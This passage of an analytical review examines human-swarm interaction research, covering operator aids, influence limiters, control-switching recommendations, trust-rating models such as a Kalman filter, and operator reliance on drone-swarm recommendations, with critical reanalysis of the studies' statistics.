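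The software used a search method that finds the best sequence for a given set of decision times, as Nagavalli, Chakraborty and Sycara (2017) had proved in *Automated Sequencing of Swarm Behaviors for Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms*. Participants who had the aid still used it for only 25.3% of their sequences. They completed 74.2% of the maps, compared with 76.6% for the group without it, and their paths were not significantly shorter. They rated the system's usability at 67.3 on average, compared with 75.2 for the other group, a difference just short of significance (p = .074).

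Li and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles the problem with timing advice. If the durations were too short for the robots to reach the destination, the software chose the path that ended nearest to it, even if an obstacle lay between the end of the path and the destination. This solved the problem the software was given, but to the user it seemed to have missed an obvious obstacle. The software could also take up to eight seconds to respond.

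Frequent users of the aid produced shorter paths, but they chose how much to use it, so they may have been better at the task anyway. The comparison between the groups is also flawed, because only the group without the aid saw the best sequence for their durations after each training map. That extra feedback may have hidden some of the aid's benefit. The study shows that people may leave a mathematically optimal aid unused, but not how often they would refuse advice to wait.

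Software that could give such advice already exists in research form. *On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (2017) describes an algorithm that chooses both the behaviours and their durations. The durations are only locally optimal: small changes would not improve them, but a very different schedule might. An operator who tried a slightly earlier or later command in a simulator could therefore find no improvement, even if the schedule was far from the best.

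A designer could also show operators what they need to know and let them decide, as the consensus display does. Experiments with teams of independent robots give this some support. In one that Sycara describes, operators searched for victims while dealing with failed robots. They did better with an alarm panel listing every failed robot than with a queue that directed them to one robot at a time. All the failures were alike, so the order of repair should not have mattered. In a second experiment, some failures took longer to fix than others. Operators using a queue that put the quickest repairs first did as well on repairs as those using the panel, and they had a lower workload and missed fewer victims. Direct instructions can therefore help when the software has useful information about the order of the work.

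### Limiting what the operator can change

Another approach is to let the operator act at any time but limit how far a command can move the swarm. *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* (Crandall, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) argues for this because a swarm that can survive the loss of many robots may still fail through one person's mistake. The swarm in the paper was modelled on honeybees choosing a nest. Robots leave a central hub, find possible sites and return to advertise them, advertising better sites more. Other robots visit the advertised sites and may advertise them too. Once enough robots support one site, the whole swarm moves there.

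Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall tested such limits on a similar swarm in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*. Operators placed beacons on a map to attract robots to a location. In simulations, a stubborn operator who relied on false information could use a strong type of beacon to drive the swarm to any site, while a weaker type more often let the robots choose the best site. When the best site lay behind traps that the operator didn't know about, the swarm lost at least 80% of its robots with the strong beacons and no more than 21% with the weak ones.

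The researchers then built a limiter that adjusted the operator's influence during the mission. After a beacon had attracted between one and five robots in some direction, it could attract no more until robots came back from there. This gave the swarm a chance to learn about a site before sending many robots to it. The limiter worked well with simulated operators. When the operator updated its beliefs as reports came in, the swarm chose the best site in 63% of runs with the limiter. Without the limiter, it did so in 42% of runs with one beacon at a time and 46% with eight.

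Thirty-six people, most of them students, then took part in three missions each. Their map was either accurate, missing some sites (including the best one), or wrong about the sites' quality. Each cell below shows the number of successes in 12 missions.

| | Accurate map | Missing sites | Wrong qualities | Total out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 | 8 | 11 | 25 |
| One beacon | 11 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
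| One beacon with limiter | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |

The limiter did worst overall. Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that low influence is best when the operator has good information and high influence is best when the information is poor. The statistics support a weaker claim, that the effect of influence depended on the information (p = .024). With only 12 missions per condition, most of the individual differences were not significant. Among missions with the same kind of map, the only significant difference was between eight beacons and the limiter when the qualities were wrong (p = .029).

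The simulated operators were a poor guide to what people would do. One kept placing beacons on the site that its initial map labelled as best. With eight beacons and a map that gave the wrong site qualities, it failed in all 30 runs, while people in the same condition succeeded in 11 of 12 missions. People with eight beacons were more inclined to explore and check the map. A limit meant to contain a stubborn operator also restricted operators who were using their influence to check whether they were wrong.

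The same swarm chose the best site in only about 34% of runs when left alone, while people succeeded in 60% of their missions. This counts against the idea that operators of such a swarm should mostly avoid intervening. They did sometimes intervene too much: in 7 of the 36 missions with eight beacons, the swarm failed to settle on any site in about 16 minutes, and persistent use of beacons was one of the main causes. But 6 of the 36 missions with the limiter also ended without a choice. A swarm can get stuck between two sites of similar quality, and the limiter left people too little influence to make it settle on one.

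### A slower collective that chooses better

Better local rules can reduce the operator's need to intervene. Bee-like swarms tend to favour nearby sites because robots can visit and report on them more often. In the ten environments that Crandall and colleagues simulated, most of the robots usually committed to the best site. But in two of them, an adequate site lay near the hub and the best one was farther away, near traps and obstacles. Only 8.8% of the robots committed to the best site in one of these environments, and 3.3% in the other.

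*Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021) compares a model based on insect colonies with a new one designed to reduce this kind of bias. Without an operator, the new model was slower, but it was 57% more accurate when the best target was harder to evaluate than poorer ones. In trials where one person supervised four simulated collectives, teams with the new model were 25% more accurate on difficult decisions and needed less influence from the operator.

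Impatient operators could have responded to the slower model by pushing the robots towards the nearest acceptable target, which would have cancelled the model's advantage. The supervised results suggest this did not happen often enough to matter. They don't show that the operators understood why the robots were slow, since people may have intervened less because there were fewer bad choices to correct.

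Operators can't assume that a swarm that decides slowly is deciding well. When Ashcraft and colleagues added robots to their swarm, it took longer to choose a site and chose the best one more often. When they instead increased the number of sites from 6 to 48, the swarm took more than two and a half times as long, and its success rate fell from 65% to 39%.

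## A search swarm that recommends handing over control

A designer can limit an operator throughout a mission, as Ashcraft and colleagues did, or let the operator and the software take turns steering. In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues (2018) tested turn-taking with a system that recommends when to switch control.

The 20 participants had never controlled a swarm. They used 32 robots to search a simulated field, 200 metres square, that contained obstacles and 100 hidden targets. A target counted as found once a single robot had sensed it for a set time. The 2012 foraging experiment required six robots at once, so keeping the swarm together mattered more there.

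Each participant completed three five-minute trials in each of three conditions. In the manual condition, they set the swarm's heading by drawing a line on the screen. A few leader robots received the heading and passed it on to their neighbours. The robots avoided obstacles by themselves, but the swarm could not set a new heading, so if it entered a dead end, it stayed there until the participant steered it out. In the autonomous condition, a search algorithm set every heading and the participant only watched. The algorithm was certain to cover the whole field if given enough time. In the mixed condition, both the participant and the algorithm could steer the swarm.

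### From alert to forced switch

Mixed trials started with the algorithm in control. The screen showed how many targets the swarm had found in the last 15 seconds, and a red alert appeared when this number fell below three. (This threshold comes from Li's fuller account, while Nam and colleagues' wording would include exactly three.) If the number stayed low for 10 seconds, the system recommended a change of control and started a 10-second countdown. The participant could make the change at once by pressing a key, or take over from the algorithm by drawing a heading. If the participant did nothing, the system forced the switch when the countdown ended. The participant could then reverse it with the key or a new heading.

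Ignoring the recommendation therefore had the same result as accepting it. With some mission planners, by contrast, operators can ignore a prompt and keep the old plan. Researchers distinguish management by consent, in which the system acts only if the operator agrees, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator objects. The mixed condition began as management by consent and became management by exception when the countdown ran out. Nam and colleagues cite an experiment with several simulated aircraft in which people gave higher trust ratings under management by consent. According to *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), performance was also best under consent.

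A forced switch is riskier when it gives control to the participant than when it gives control to the algorithm. The algorithm continues the search even if the participant is distracted, but if a distracted participant is given control, nobody is steering and the swarm may end up in a dead end.

The recommendation also rested on weak evidence. A low count doesn't show that the other controller would find more targets. The swarm found an average of 3.7 targets every 15 seconds in the manual condition and 2.8 in the autonomous condition. If finds came at random at those rates, the count would be below three about 28% of the time with a person steering and 47% of the time with the algorithm. Targets also run out, so someone who has already found 70 of the 100 will probably have a low count however well they search, and the system may then recommend handing over to a slower searcher.

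### Whether the switches helped

The averages for the three conditions were as follows.

| | Manual | Mixed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 100 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.6 |
| Trust rating, from −10 to +10 | 5.086 | 4.014 | 2.571 |

In the mixed condition, the algorithm was in control 38% of the time. If the swarm had found targets at the manual rate for 62% of a trial and at the autonomous rate for the rest, it would have found about 67, almost exactly as many as it did find. So we see no sign that control switched at especially useful moments. The estimate is rough, since targets are easier to find early in a trial, but a swarm with well-timed switches should have found more targets than that.

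Nam and colleagues conclude that mixed control can balance trust and workload "while not reducing task performance significantly", but it appears from their figures that it did reduce performance significantly. Mixed control fell short of manual control by 7.9 targets, more than four times the standard error for the difference between any two conditions, which is about 1.8 targets based on their overall test (F = 55.18). Participants rated their workload much lower in the autonomous condition than in the other two, so mixed control did not clearly save them effort either.

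Combining the two kinds of control can work better than this. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013), in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, also studied a search in which an operator could direct the robots or let them spread out by themselves. The swarm needed some human influence when there were many obstacles and narrow passages, but beyond a certain point more influence made it perform worse. According to Nam and colleagues, operators in that experiment did best when they used both modes. So there may well be a good moment to hand over control, even if a low count is a poor way to find it.

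### What it means to follow a recommendation

Nam and colleagues report that participants followed the recommendation to switch 99.18% of the time. This figure, which seems to show extreme overreliance, is hard to reconcile with the others they report. In an average trial, participants made 6.5 switches themselves, and the system forced another 5.05, which it did only when a participant let the countdown run out. If following a recommendation means acting on it in time, participants could have followed only about 56% of the recommendations.

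The higher figure may count a forced switch as followed unless the participant reversed it. Or it may be the share of participants' own switches that came after a recommendation, which would be high because they made almost none without one. Nam and colleagues don't report how many forced switches participants reversed. Even if reversals were rare, a participant who didn't reverse a switch may have agreed with it, not cared, or not noticed.

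It is also unknown which recommendations were right. Switches alternate in direction, so about half of them must have moved control from the participant to the algorithm, which was the weaker searcher on average. Some of those may still have been good decisions, for instance when a participant had no idea where to go next. Researchers could find out by having the system withhold a random half of its recommendations, then comparing what the swarm finds in the next minute when a recommendation is given and when it is withheld. That would show whether following the advice helps for each direction of switch.

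Control changed hands about every 26 seconds, which may have been too often. A swarm needs time to agree on a new heading and reach a new area, so the count could stay low for a while after a good decision. If the count did not restart at each switch, the new controller also began with the old one's poor results. The system may therefore have sometimes recommended another switch before the last one could take effect, which is the same mistake operators make when they overlook neglect benevolence.

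### Less trust in a weaker searcher

Participants rated their trust with a slider. A prompt appeared every 30 seconds, but they could move the slider at any time. The ratings followed the same order as the number of targets found.

Nam and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the autonomous swarm least because they disliked having no say in its decisions. But the algorithm also found a quarter fewer targets than the participants did, so lower trust was partly warranted. The swarm did best when participants had the most control, so the averages alone can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by testing an algorithm that searches better than people. If participants still trusted the autonomous swarm least, the lack of control would be the likelier reason.

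One comparison does favour the explanation based on control. In the mixed condition, participants gave an average rating of 3.706 while the algorithm was steering, over a point higher than in the autonomous condition, where the same algorithm steered but they could not take over. Their average while they steered was 4.062, not significantly different from 3.706 (p = .54). However, being able to take over also let them cut short the algorithm's worst stretches, so they may have trusted it more because they saw less of its poor searching.

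These averages are also imprecise. The test of the ratings (F = 3.35, p = .042) implies that individual participants' averages typically differed from the group's by about three points. Only the gap between manual and autonomous control is clearly larger than chance would explain. In a survey after each set of trials, participants reported significantly more trust in mixed than in autonomous control (p = .001), but judging by its degrees of freedom, this test probably included only 15 of the 20 people.

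The ratings cannot show whether anyone's trust was well calibrated, because no number on the slider is the correct one for a swarm that finds 56 targets. The right amount of trust also depends on the mission. In a search with no time limit, a method certain to cover the whole field might deserve more trust than a person who could miss a corner.

### Trust when people stepped in

Participants' trust ratings averaged 1.858 when they switched control themselves and 3.954 when the system forced the switch. The second figure is close to the average for the whole condition, so trust was unusually low only when participants chose to switch. These ratings are from the moment of the switch, so they can't show whether trust had been falling beforehand.

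The number of switches a participant made was not correlated with their average trust. With only 20 participants, this is weak evidence against the idea that distrustful people act while trusting people let the countdown run, and that a few distrustful participants therefore made most of the switches.

A low rating is also ambiguous, because Nam and colleagues asked participants to rate the whole system, including the robots, the search algorithm, the interface and the recommendations. Their average of 1.858 combines both directions of switching. A participant who takes over from the algorithm has probably lost trust in it, but one who hands control to it may be frustrated with their own steering. The number of switches is also uncertain, because the statistical test implies 1,047 and the averages per trial imply 693.

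The ratings also fell when participants corrected the swarm's course, though by much less. Nam and colleagues identified corrections by the length of the line a participant drew. In their earlier work, participants tended to draw short lines when they were dissatisfied with how the swarm was moving, and long ones when they had decided to search somewhere else.

| Average trust rating | During corrections | At all other times |
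|---|---|---|
| Manual condition | 4.789 | 5.114 |
| Mixed condition | 3.445 | 4.040 |

The differences are about a third of a point and six tenths of a point on a slider that covers 20 points. Nam and colleagues report t values of 25.98 and 32.76, where about 2 is usually enough for significance. The values are this large because they treated every record as a separate observation, and the simulator made 60 records a second. That gives more than a million observations in each condition, but a participant who left the slider alone between two prompts supplied the same rating 1,800 times.

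They justify this by the low intraclass correlations, which measure how much observations in the same group resemble each other. But low correlations for most variables don't make 1,800 copies of one rating independent evidence. The t value grows with the square root of the number of observations, so counting each rating once would divide the t values by about 42, leaving roughly 0.6 and 0.8. This correction is too severe if participants often moved the slider between prompts. A better test would calculate the difference for each participant and check whether it was consistent across all 20.

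The paper also gives the same two t values for differences in the number of targets found, so at least one set is probably a copying error. This analysis is poor evidence that participants trusted the swarm less when they corrected it, though that may well be true.

### Judging a swarm by its appearance

Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that operators of a similar search swarm based their trust more on its physical characteristics than on its performance. Their trust ratings were most closely related to how well the robots' headings agreed and how widely the robots were spread out. The paper's explanation is that operators can't easily see how well a swarm is performing.

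In the 2018 experiment, the screen showed the number of targets found, both in total and recently. But this number was hard to judge because participants didn't know where the remaining targets were. Three targets in 15 seconds might be excellent in one part of the field and poor in another. By contrast, anyone can see at once whether the robots are moving in the same direction.

This cue is more useful for some tasks than others. A compact swarm with matching headings suited the 2012 task, but under the 2018 rule it may waste time because several robots search the same ground. A swarm can also look orderly while crossing an empty part of the field. Appearance is a better guide when it reveals a real fault, such as some robots failing.

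The 2018 results also show little relationship between trust and the number of targets found. The average correlations were −0.077 in the manual condition, −0.014 in the mixed condition and 0.135 in the autonomous condition. Even the largest accounts for less than 2% of the variation in trust. However, Nam and colleagues seem to have used the running total of targets, which can only rise during a trial. Trust can rise and fall, so it might follow recent success closely and still have almost no correlation with the total.

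Nam and colleagues take the higher correlation in the autonomous condition to mean that people judge a swarm's performance better when they only watch. As further support, they report that in the mixed condition the correlation was significant while the algorithm was steering (0.27, p = .041) but not while the participant was (0.12, p = .362). This doesn't show that the two correlations differ, because the p-values imply only about 57 trials for each, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Watching may free people's attention, as Nam and colleagues suggest, but these data are weak evidence that it does.

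In the manual condition, participants made corrections when the robots' headings varied more than usual and the swarm covered a smaller area, but in the mixed condition they did so when the headings varied less and the swarm covered a larger area. Nam and colleagues suggest that participants were trying to counteract the algorithm, which scattered the robots' headings and seemed to draw the robots closer together.

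A simpler explanation is that "all other times" in the mixed condition includes the 38% of the time when the algorithm was steering. The average heading variance was 13.99 while participants steered and 21.17 while the algorithm did. Weighting these by time gives an average of 16.7, close to the reported 16.79 for times without corrections. The variance during corrections, 14.20, is close to the average for manual steering. The areas fit the same pattern. The reversal would therefore appear even if participants paid no attention to the swarm's appearance when deciding to correct it.

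People form preferences among swarms based on appearance when they have no other information. In *Individual and Team Trust Preferences for Robotic Swarm Behaviors*, Vella, Williams and colleagues (2022) showed 43 online participants pairs of films in which swarms circled, moved as a herd, followed a leader or formed a shape, and asked which swarm in each pair they trusted more. Participants saw no task results, so the survey can't show whether they would have kept their preferences after seeing the swarms succeed or fail.

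### Trust before and after using the swarm

Nam and colleagues also report that trust fell in all three conditions after people used the swarm, and fell least with mixed control. They attribute the fall to how hard the swarm was to control and understand, though it might suggest that participants expected a capable swarm and were disappointed.

But the two surveys measured different things. Before the experiment, participants answered questions about their trust in autonomy in general, and afterwards about the swarm they had just supervised. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker, 2018) cites evidence that a person's general readiness to trust automation is distinct from their trust in a particular system. Someone who trusts autopilots and lifts might give autonomy a high rating but expect little from 32 simulated robots. Their second rating would then be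 lower even if the swarm performed as they expected.

Subtracting the first rating doesn't help to compare the conditions either. Each participant took the general survey only once, so the same number is subtracted from all three of their later ratings, and the differences between conditions don't change. The finding that trust fell least with mixed control is therefore the same as the finding that it was highest there afterwards. For example, if someone scores 4 at first, then 3.5 for mixed control and 2.5 for autonomous control, the falls are 0.5 and 1.5, which differ by 1, as the later ratings do.

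Here too, researchers could look for a mismatch by comparing, for instance, how many targets participants predict the swarm will find with how many it finds. They would also need to ask participants how much they trust this particular swarm before and after the search. A fall in trust could improve calibration, for example if participants had expected the algorithm to find 90 targets and it found 56.

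### Li's model of changing trust

Li used the data from this experiment to build a model that estimates an operator's trust second by second. The model is a Kalman filter, which uses noisy measurements to estimate something that can't be observed directly, such as an aircraft's exact position. The filter predicts the next value and corrects the prediction when a measurement arrives.

The hidden value here is trust, x. Li rescaled the slider so that −10 became 0 and +10 became 1. The model has two equations:

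x(k) = x(k−1) + B·u(k−1) + w(k−1)

z(k−τ) = C·x(k) + v(k)

In the first, k counts seconds and u records the participant's corrections and any changes of control, whether the participant or the system made them. B is how much each of these events affects trust, and w is random disturbance. If none of these events occurs, trust changes only by w.

The second equation describes feedback from the screen. The measurement z records whether the swarm has just found a target, and whether the variation in headings and the area covered have gone up or down. C links these to trust, and v is random error. Feedback affects trust τ seconds after it appears on the screen.

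The filter makes its prediction, written with a minus sign, before it uses the feedback:

x⁻ = x(k−1) + B·u(k−1)

P⁻ = P(k−1) + Q

P is the uncertainty of the estimate, and Q is the uncertainty added each second. The filter then corrects the prediction. With only one kind of feedback, the equations are

K = P⁻C / (C²P⁻ + R)

x(k) = x⁻ + K·[z(k−τ) − C·x⁻]

P(k) = (1 − KC)·P⁻

R is the uncertainty of the feedback. K, the gain, sets how strongly a surprise changes the estimate. Li used Q = 0.001 and R = 1 for everyone.

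Suppose a participant's trust is 0.70, or +4 on the slider, and they correct the swarm's course. Let B be −0.05 for a correction, C be 0.1 for finding a target, τ be 10 seconds, and P be 0.099. The prediction is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, and its uncertainty is 0.1. The swarm found a target ten seconds ago, so z is 1. The gain is 0.01/1.001, or about 0.01. The expected feedback was 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065, so the surprise is 1 − 0.065 = 0.935. Multiplying the surprise by the gain adds about 0.009 to the prediction. The new estimate is 0.659, or about +3.2 on the slider. The participant's correction lowered the estimate by one point on the slider, and finding the target restored less than a fifth of that.

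Li based the model on Thomas Sheridan's proposal that trust changes first with what the operator expects a command to achieve, and again when the result appears. The model captures little of this. Someone who sends a command usually expects it to help, but Li allowed corrections only to lower trust or leave it unchanged. In effect, the model treats a correction as evidence that trust has already fallen. Li also argues that taking over from the algorithm indicates falling trust, but then states a rule that gives this effect the opposite sign.

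Comparing the feedback with what the operator expected also makes little difference to how much trust changes. C is never more than 0.1 in size, so the expected feedback is always close to zero. If trust in the example had been 0.20 instead of 0.65 before the correction, finding a target would have added about 0.010 instead of 0.009.

### How well the model predicts ratings

Li fitted B, C and τ to the first two trials, separately for each participant and condition, and then predicted the ratings in the third. He compared the errors with those of two other models. The first, from *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020), uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's actions which states of the swarm they prefer. The second, a dynamic Bayesian network developed for a person supervising a single robot, updates the probability of each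 level of trust as new evidence arrives.

The table shows the root mean square error, a kind of average in which large errors count more. An error of 0.1 equals two points on the slider.

| | Manual | Mixed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's Kalman filter | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.116 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.159 | 0.148 | 0.174 |
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 0.264 | 0.233 | 0.245 |

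The Kalman filter had significantly smaller errors than both alternatives in every condition (p < .001). But it also used each participant's average rating from the first two trials. Participants' averages typically differed from the group's by about three points, or 0.15 on Li's scale, so knowing a participant's average could by itself make a prediction fairly accurate. Li doesn't report the accuracy of a model that predicts that average for the whole third trial, so it isn't clear how much the filter's equations improve the predictions.

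The Bayesian network was also at a disadvantage. It normally uses people's reports of their trust and of changes in it, but the experiment did not collect reports of change, and Li withheld the trust ratings during testing because the other models had to predict them. *A Kalman estimation model of human trust in supervisory control* (Li, Lewis and Sycara, 2020) also reports that the filter outperforms the alternatives, but it uses data from the same experiment, so it is not an independent test.

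The filter was about equally accurate in all three conditions. Li argues from this that the swarm's appearance must be the strongest influence on trust, because it was the only input the conditions shared. That conclusion needs caution, because the model also used newly found targets and each participant's earlier average in all three.

The other concerns the time lag, which was around 10 seconds. As Li says, this includes the delays of the swarm and its operator as well as the time people take to report a change, which could be most of the lag. If participants moved the slider only when prompted, the rating on record would be 15 seconds old on average. A lag of 10 seconds therefore doesn't show that people need 10 seconds to notice what a swarm is doing. Researchers could separate the reporting time from the other delays by changing the interval between prompts and seeing whether the lag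 changes with it.

Li hopes a future system could use such estimates to adapt to its operator, for example by explaining its behavior or handing over control when trust drops. It could also warn an operator who expects too much. To choose between these responses, the system would need to estimate how much trust is warranted at that moment, as well as how much the operator has. In the 2018 experiment, a system that tried to restore trust whenever trust fell would often have encouraged people to rely on a search algorithm that found fewer targets than they did.

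## A drone swarm that recommends which targets to collect

Nam and colleagues could not tell when their system was right to recommend switching control. *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) avoided this problem by using a simulated swarm of unmanned aerial vehicles on foraging missions. The swarm recommended whether to collect each possible target based on what the vehicles had sensed, and a participant accepted or rejected the recommendation. Thirty-two people took part, and the researchers varied how reliable the recommendations were.

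When the swarm was highly reliable, participants accepted more of its correct recommendations but rejected fewer of its wrong ones. A correct-rejection rate is usually the share of wrong recommendations that people reject, so it would not fall just because the swarm made fewer mistakes. Participants became more inclined to accept whatever the swarm recommended, including its errors.

### What checking adds to a good system

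A hypothetical example shows how this pattern can affect the quality of decisions. When a system is right 70% of the time, an operator accepts 80% of its right recommendations and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. When the system is right 95% of the time, the same operator accepts 95% of the right recommendations but rejects only 30% of the wrong ones.

| Out of 100 recommendations | 70% reliable | 95% reliable |
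|---|---|---|
| Right ones accepted | 56 | 90.25 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 18 | 1.5 |
| Correct decisions by the operator | 74 | 91.75 |
| Correct decisions if the operator accepted everything | 70 | 95 |

The operator improves on the weaker system by catching 18 errors at the price of 14 sound recommendations. With the stronger system, the operator catches 1.5 errors and throws away 4.75 sound recommendations, and so does worse than the system would alone. Checking raises the number of correct decisions only if

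(share that are wrong) × (fraction of those rejected) > (share that are right) × (fraction of those rejected)

At 95% reliability, there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one. An operator who rejects even 5% of the right ones has to catch 95% of the wrong ones to be as accurate as the automation alone. Patton (2023) reports in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that people working with automation are often less accurate than the automation alone, because they fail to recognise when its advice is right.

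Rejecting fewer errors can still be the right response to a better system. If the operator in the example had kept the old habits with the 95% system, only 79% of the decisions would have been correct, instead of 91.75%. Nor has this operator become worse at telling good advice from bad. Psychologists measure that ability with

d′ = z(fraction of right ones accepted) − z(fraction of wrong ones accepted)

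where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that someone cannot tell right from wrong at all. The operator's d′ is about 1.1 with both systems, so all that has changed is how much doubt it takes to refuse a recommendation. On the standard model behind d′, an operator with this ability who only wanted to be right as often as possible should go much further. With the 95% system, they should accept nearly everything and reject fewer than 2% of the wrong recommendations.

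That advice is based on counting both kinds of mistake as equally bad. With the 95% system, the operator's checking does more good than harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as refusing a right one. A wasted trip is probably not that harmful, but collecting something dangerous might be.

The fall in correct rejections that Hussein and colleagues found therefore doesn't show on its own that participants relied on the swarm too much. Comparing d′ across the reliability levels would help. A lower d′ with the more reliable swarm would suggest that people examined its recommendations less carefully, while a steady d′ would suggest that they examined them as before but accepted more of them when unsure. The response times slightly favour the second explanation, because someone who stops checking should answer faster, and the study found no significant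 effect of reliability on response time. With 32 participants, though, it could have missed a modest effect.

A swarm that recommends collecting some targets and leaving others can also make two kinds of error. Patton separates agreeing with an alert from agreeing that there is nothing to act on, because false alarms mainly discourage operators from doing the first, while missed targets mainly discourage them from doing the second. On a real mission, the operator would soon learn of a mistaken recommendation to collect, because a drone would pick up something worthless, but a mistaken recommendation to leave a target might never be discovered, because the target would stay where it was. An operator who sees mostly one kind of error will tend to think the swarm is more reliable than it is.

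### How much of the effect passes through trust

Hussein and colleagues mainly wanted to know why people accept more recommendations from a more reliable swarm. One theory is that reliability raises trust, which raises reliance. Earlier experiments on this had produced conflicting results, so the researchers used mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third.

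In its simplest form, the method fits two equations:

trust = constant + a × reliability + error

reliance = constant + c′ × reliability + b × trust + error

Here, a is how much trust changes with reliability, and b is how much reliance changes with trust when reliability stays the same. Their product, a × b, is the indirect effect, the part that passes through trust. The remainder, c′, is the direct effect.

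In the constructed example, the operator accepts 68% of all recommendations from the weaker system and about 94% from the stronger one, a rise of 26 percentage points. Suppose the stronger system raises trust by two points on a ten-point scale, and each extra point of trust is associated with five more percentage points of acceptance at the same reliability. The indirect effect, through trust, is then 2 × 5 = 10 percentage points, and the direct effect is the remaining 16. Much of the direct effect may need no psychological explanation. An operator who accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before would still accept 78% of the stronger system's recommendations, ten percentage points more than before, because more of them would be right.

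Hussein and colleagues used a within-subject mediation analysis, which compares each person's results at different levels of reliability, so lasting differences between people, such as a habit of giving high ratings, cancel out. The indirect effect of reliability on reliance through trust was significant, and the researchers conclude that trust "is not a mere by-product of the interaction" and can help predict reliance.

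The claim that trust predicts reliance is the safer part of that conclusion. The experimenters controlled reliability, so they can say that it changed both trust and reliance. They did not control trust, so b is a correlation. A participant who notices that the swarm is usually right may both rate it highly and accept its advice, in which case noticing its reliability would explain both. Reliance may also influence trust. Patton mentions an early suggestion by Thomas Sheridan that people come to trust automation because they depend on it and want to think well of it. She lists the swarm experiment with two others in which trust also seemed to be a mediator, and she cautions that such results do not allow strong conclusions about how trust and reliance are related.

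A stronger test would change people's trust without changing the swarm. Researchers could tell one group that the swarm had done well on earlier missions and another that it had done badly, then give both groups identical recommendations. If the first group reported more trust, as intended, and accepted more recommendations, that would be better evidence that trust affects acceptance.

### Trusting people and people whose trust rises

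Despite the mediation result, the wider evidence is against the conclusion that operators who trust a swarm more will also rely on it more. Patton collected correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of automation and found an average of only .15, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in reliance. The correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from an experiment with six participants.

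The two findings are compatible because one concerns changes within a person and the other concerns differences between people. Suppose Ana rates her trust in a swarm at 3 out of 10 and accepts 80% of its recommendations, while Ben rates his at 7 and accepts 70%. After the swarm improves, Ana's trust rises to 5 and her acceptance rate to 90%, while Ben's rise to 9 and 80%. Trust and reliance have increased together for both of them, but Ben still accepts fewer recommendations than Ana despite trusting the swarm more. Someone who used trust ratings to predict which of them was more likely to overrely would wrongly pick Ben.

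Trust and reliance also change by different amounts. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later review of experiments that varied reliability, found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. A designer who used trust ratings to predict behaviour could greatly overestimate how much operators' behaviour would change.

Sometimes trust ratings do not predict behaviour. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 military aviators several simulated flying tasks at once, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how they used it (all p > .48). They were more likely to hand over tasks that kept changing, such as tracking,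 and more likely to follow the system's prompts when their workload was high. The sample was too small to rule out a modest influence of trust. The aviators were also deciding whether to switch automation on, whereas participants in the swarm study judged one recommendation at a time.

In *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass cite experiments in which people relied on automation less in risky situations, even though they trusted it just as much. This is sensible if accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm when the risk is high. It also limits what anyone can infer from a simulator, where a bad decision has little consequence for the participant.

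### Trust based on a good record and trust based on visible reasons

Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, varied the swarm's reliability and transparency, again with 32 participants. Greater trust was associated with more acceptance and quicker responses, whether it was based on reliability or transparency. But trust based on reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections, and trust based on transparency with more.

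A plausible reason for the difference is that a swarm's good record encourages the operator to accept its next recommendation but doesn't help the operator identify which ones are wrong. If the display shows what the drones sensed and how sure the swarm is, the operator can see when a recommendation rests on a single blurred image. The reasons will look sound most of the time, so the operator comes to trust the swarm while also getting better at spotting its mistakes.

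Hussein and colleagues conclude from this that transparency is "a necessary design requirement" when people have to take part in a swarm's decisions, especially when the swarm is very reliable. The correlations do not support so strong a rule. If showing the reasons raises trust and separately helps people find errors, trust and correct rejections will be correlated even if trust itself does not help people find errors. In that case, a designer who raised trust in some other way, perhaps with a more confident tone, would not improve error detection and might make it worse.

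The rule could still be right about transparency, whatever role trust plays. Directly comparing more and less transparent displays would give better evidence for it, because the experimenters controlled that difference. The comparison would need to count the correct recommendations that operators rejected as well as the wrong ones, since a display that made operators suspicious of everything would also lead them to reject more wrong recommendations.

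Whether transparency matters most when reliability is high depends on how serious the errors are. Suppose a clearer display raises an operator's d′ from 1.1 to 2. With the 70% system, the best accuracy the operator could reach would rise from about 76% to 86%. With the 95% system, it would rise only from about 95% to 96%, because there are few errors to catch. If the aim is only to make more correct decisions, transparency helps more with the less reliable swarm.

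If accepting a wrong recommendation did 19 times as much harm as refusing a right one, however, the same improvement in the display would cut the total harm from the 95% system's operator by about 45%. This assumes that the operator sets the best threshold for refusing in each case. Requiring transparency therefore makes more sense for a highly reliable swarm that handles explosives than for one that picks up litter. Transparency also takes time to use. In some experiments with other systems it improved reliance, but in others it only slowed the work.

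### Quick advice and accurate advice

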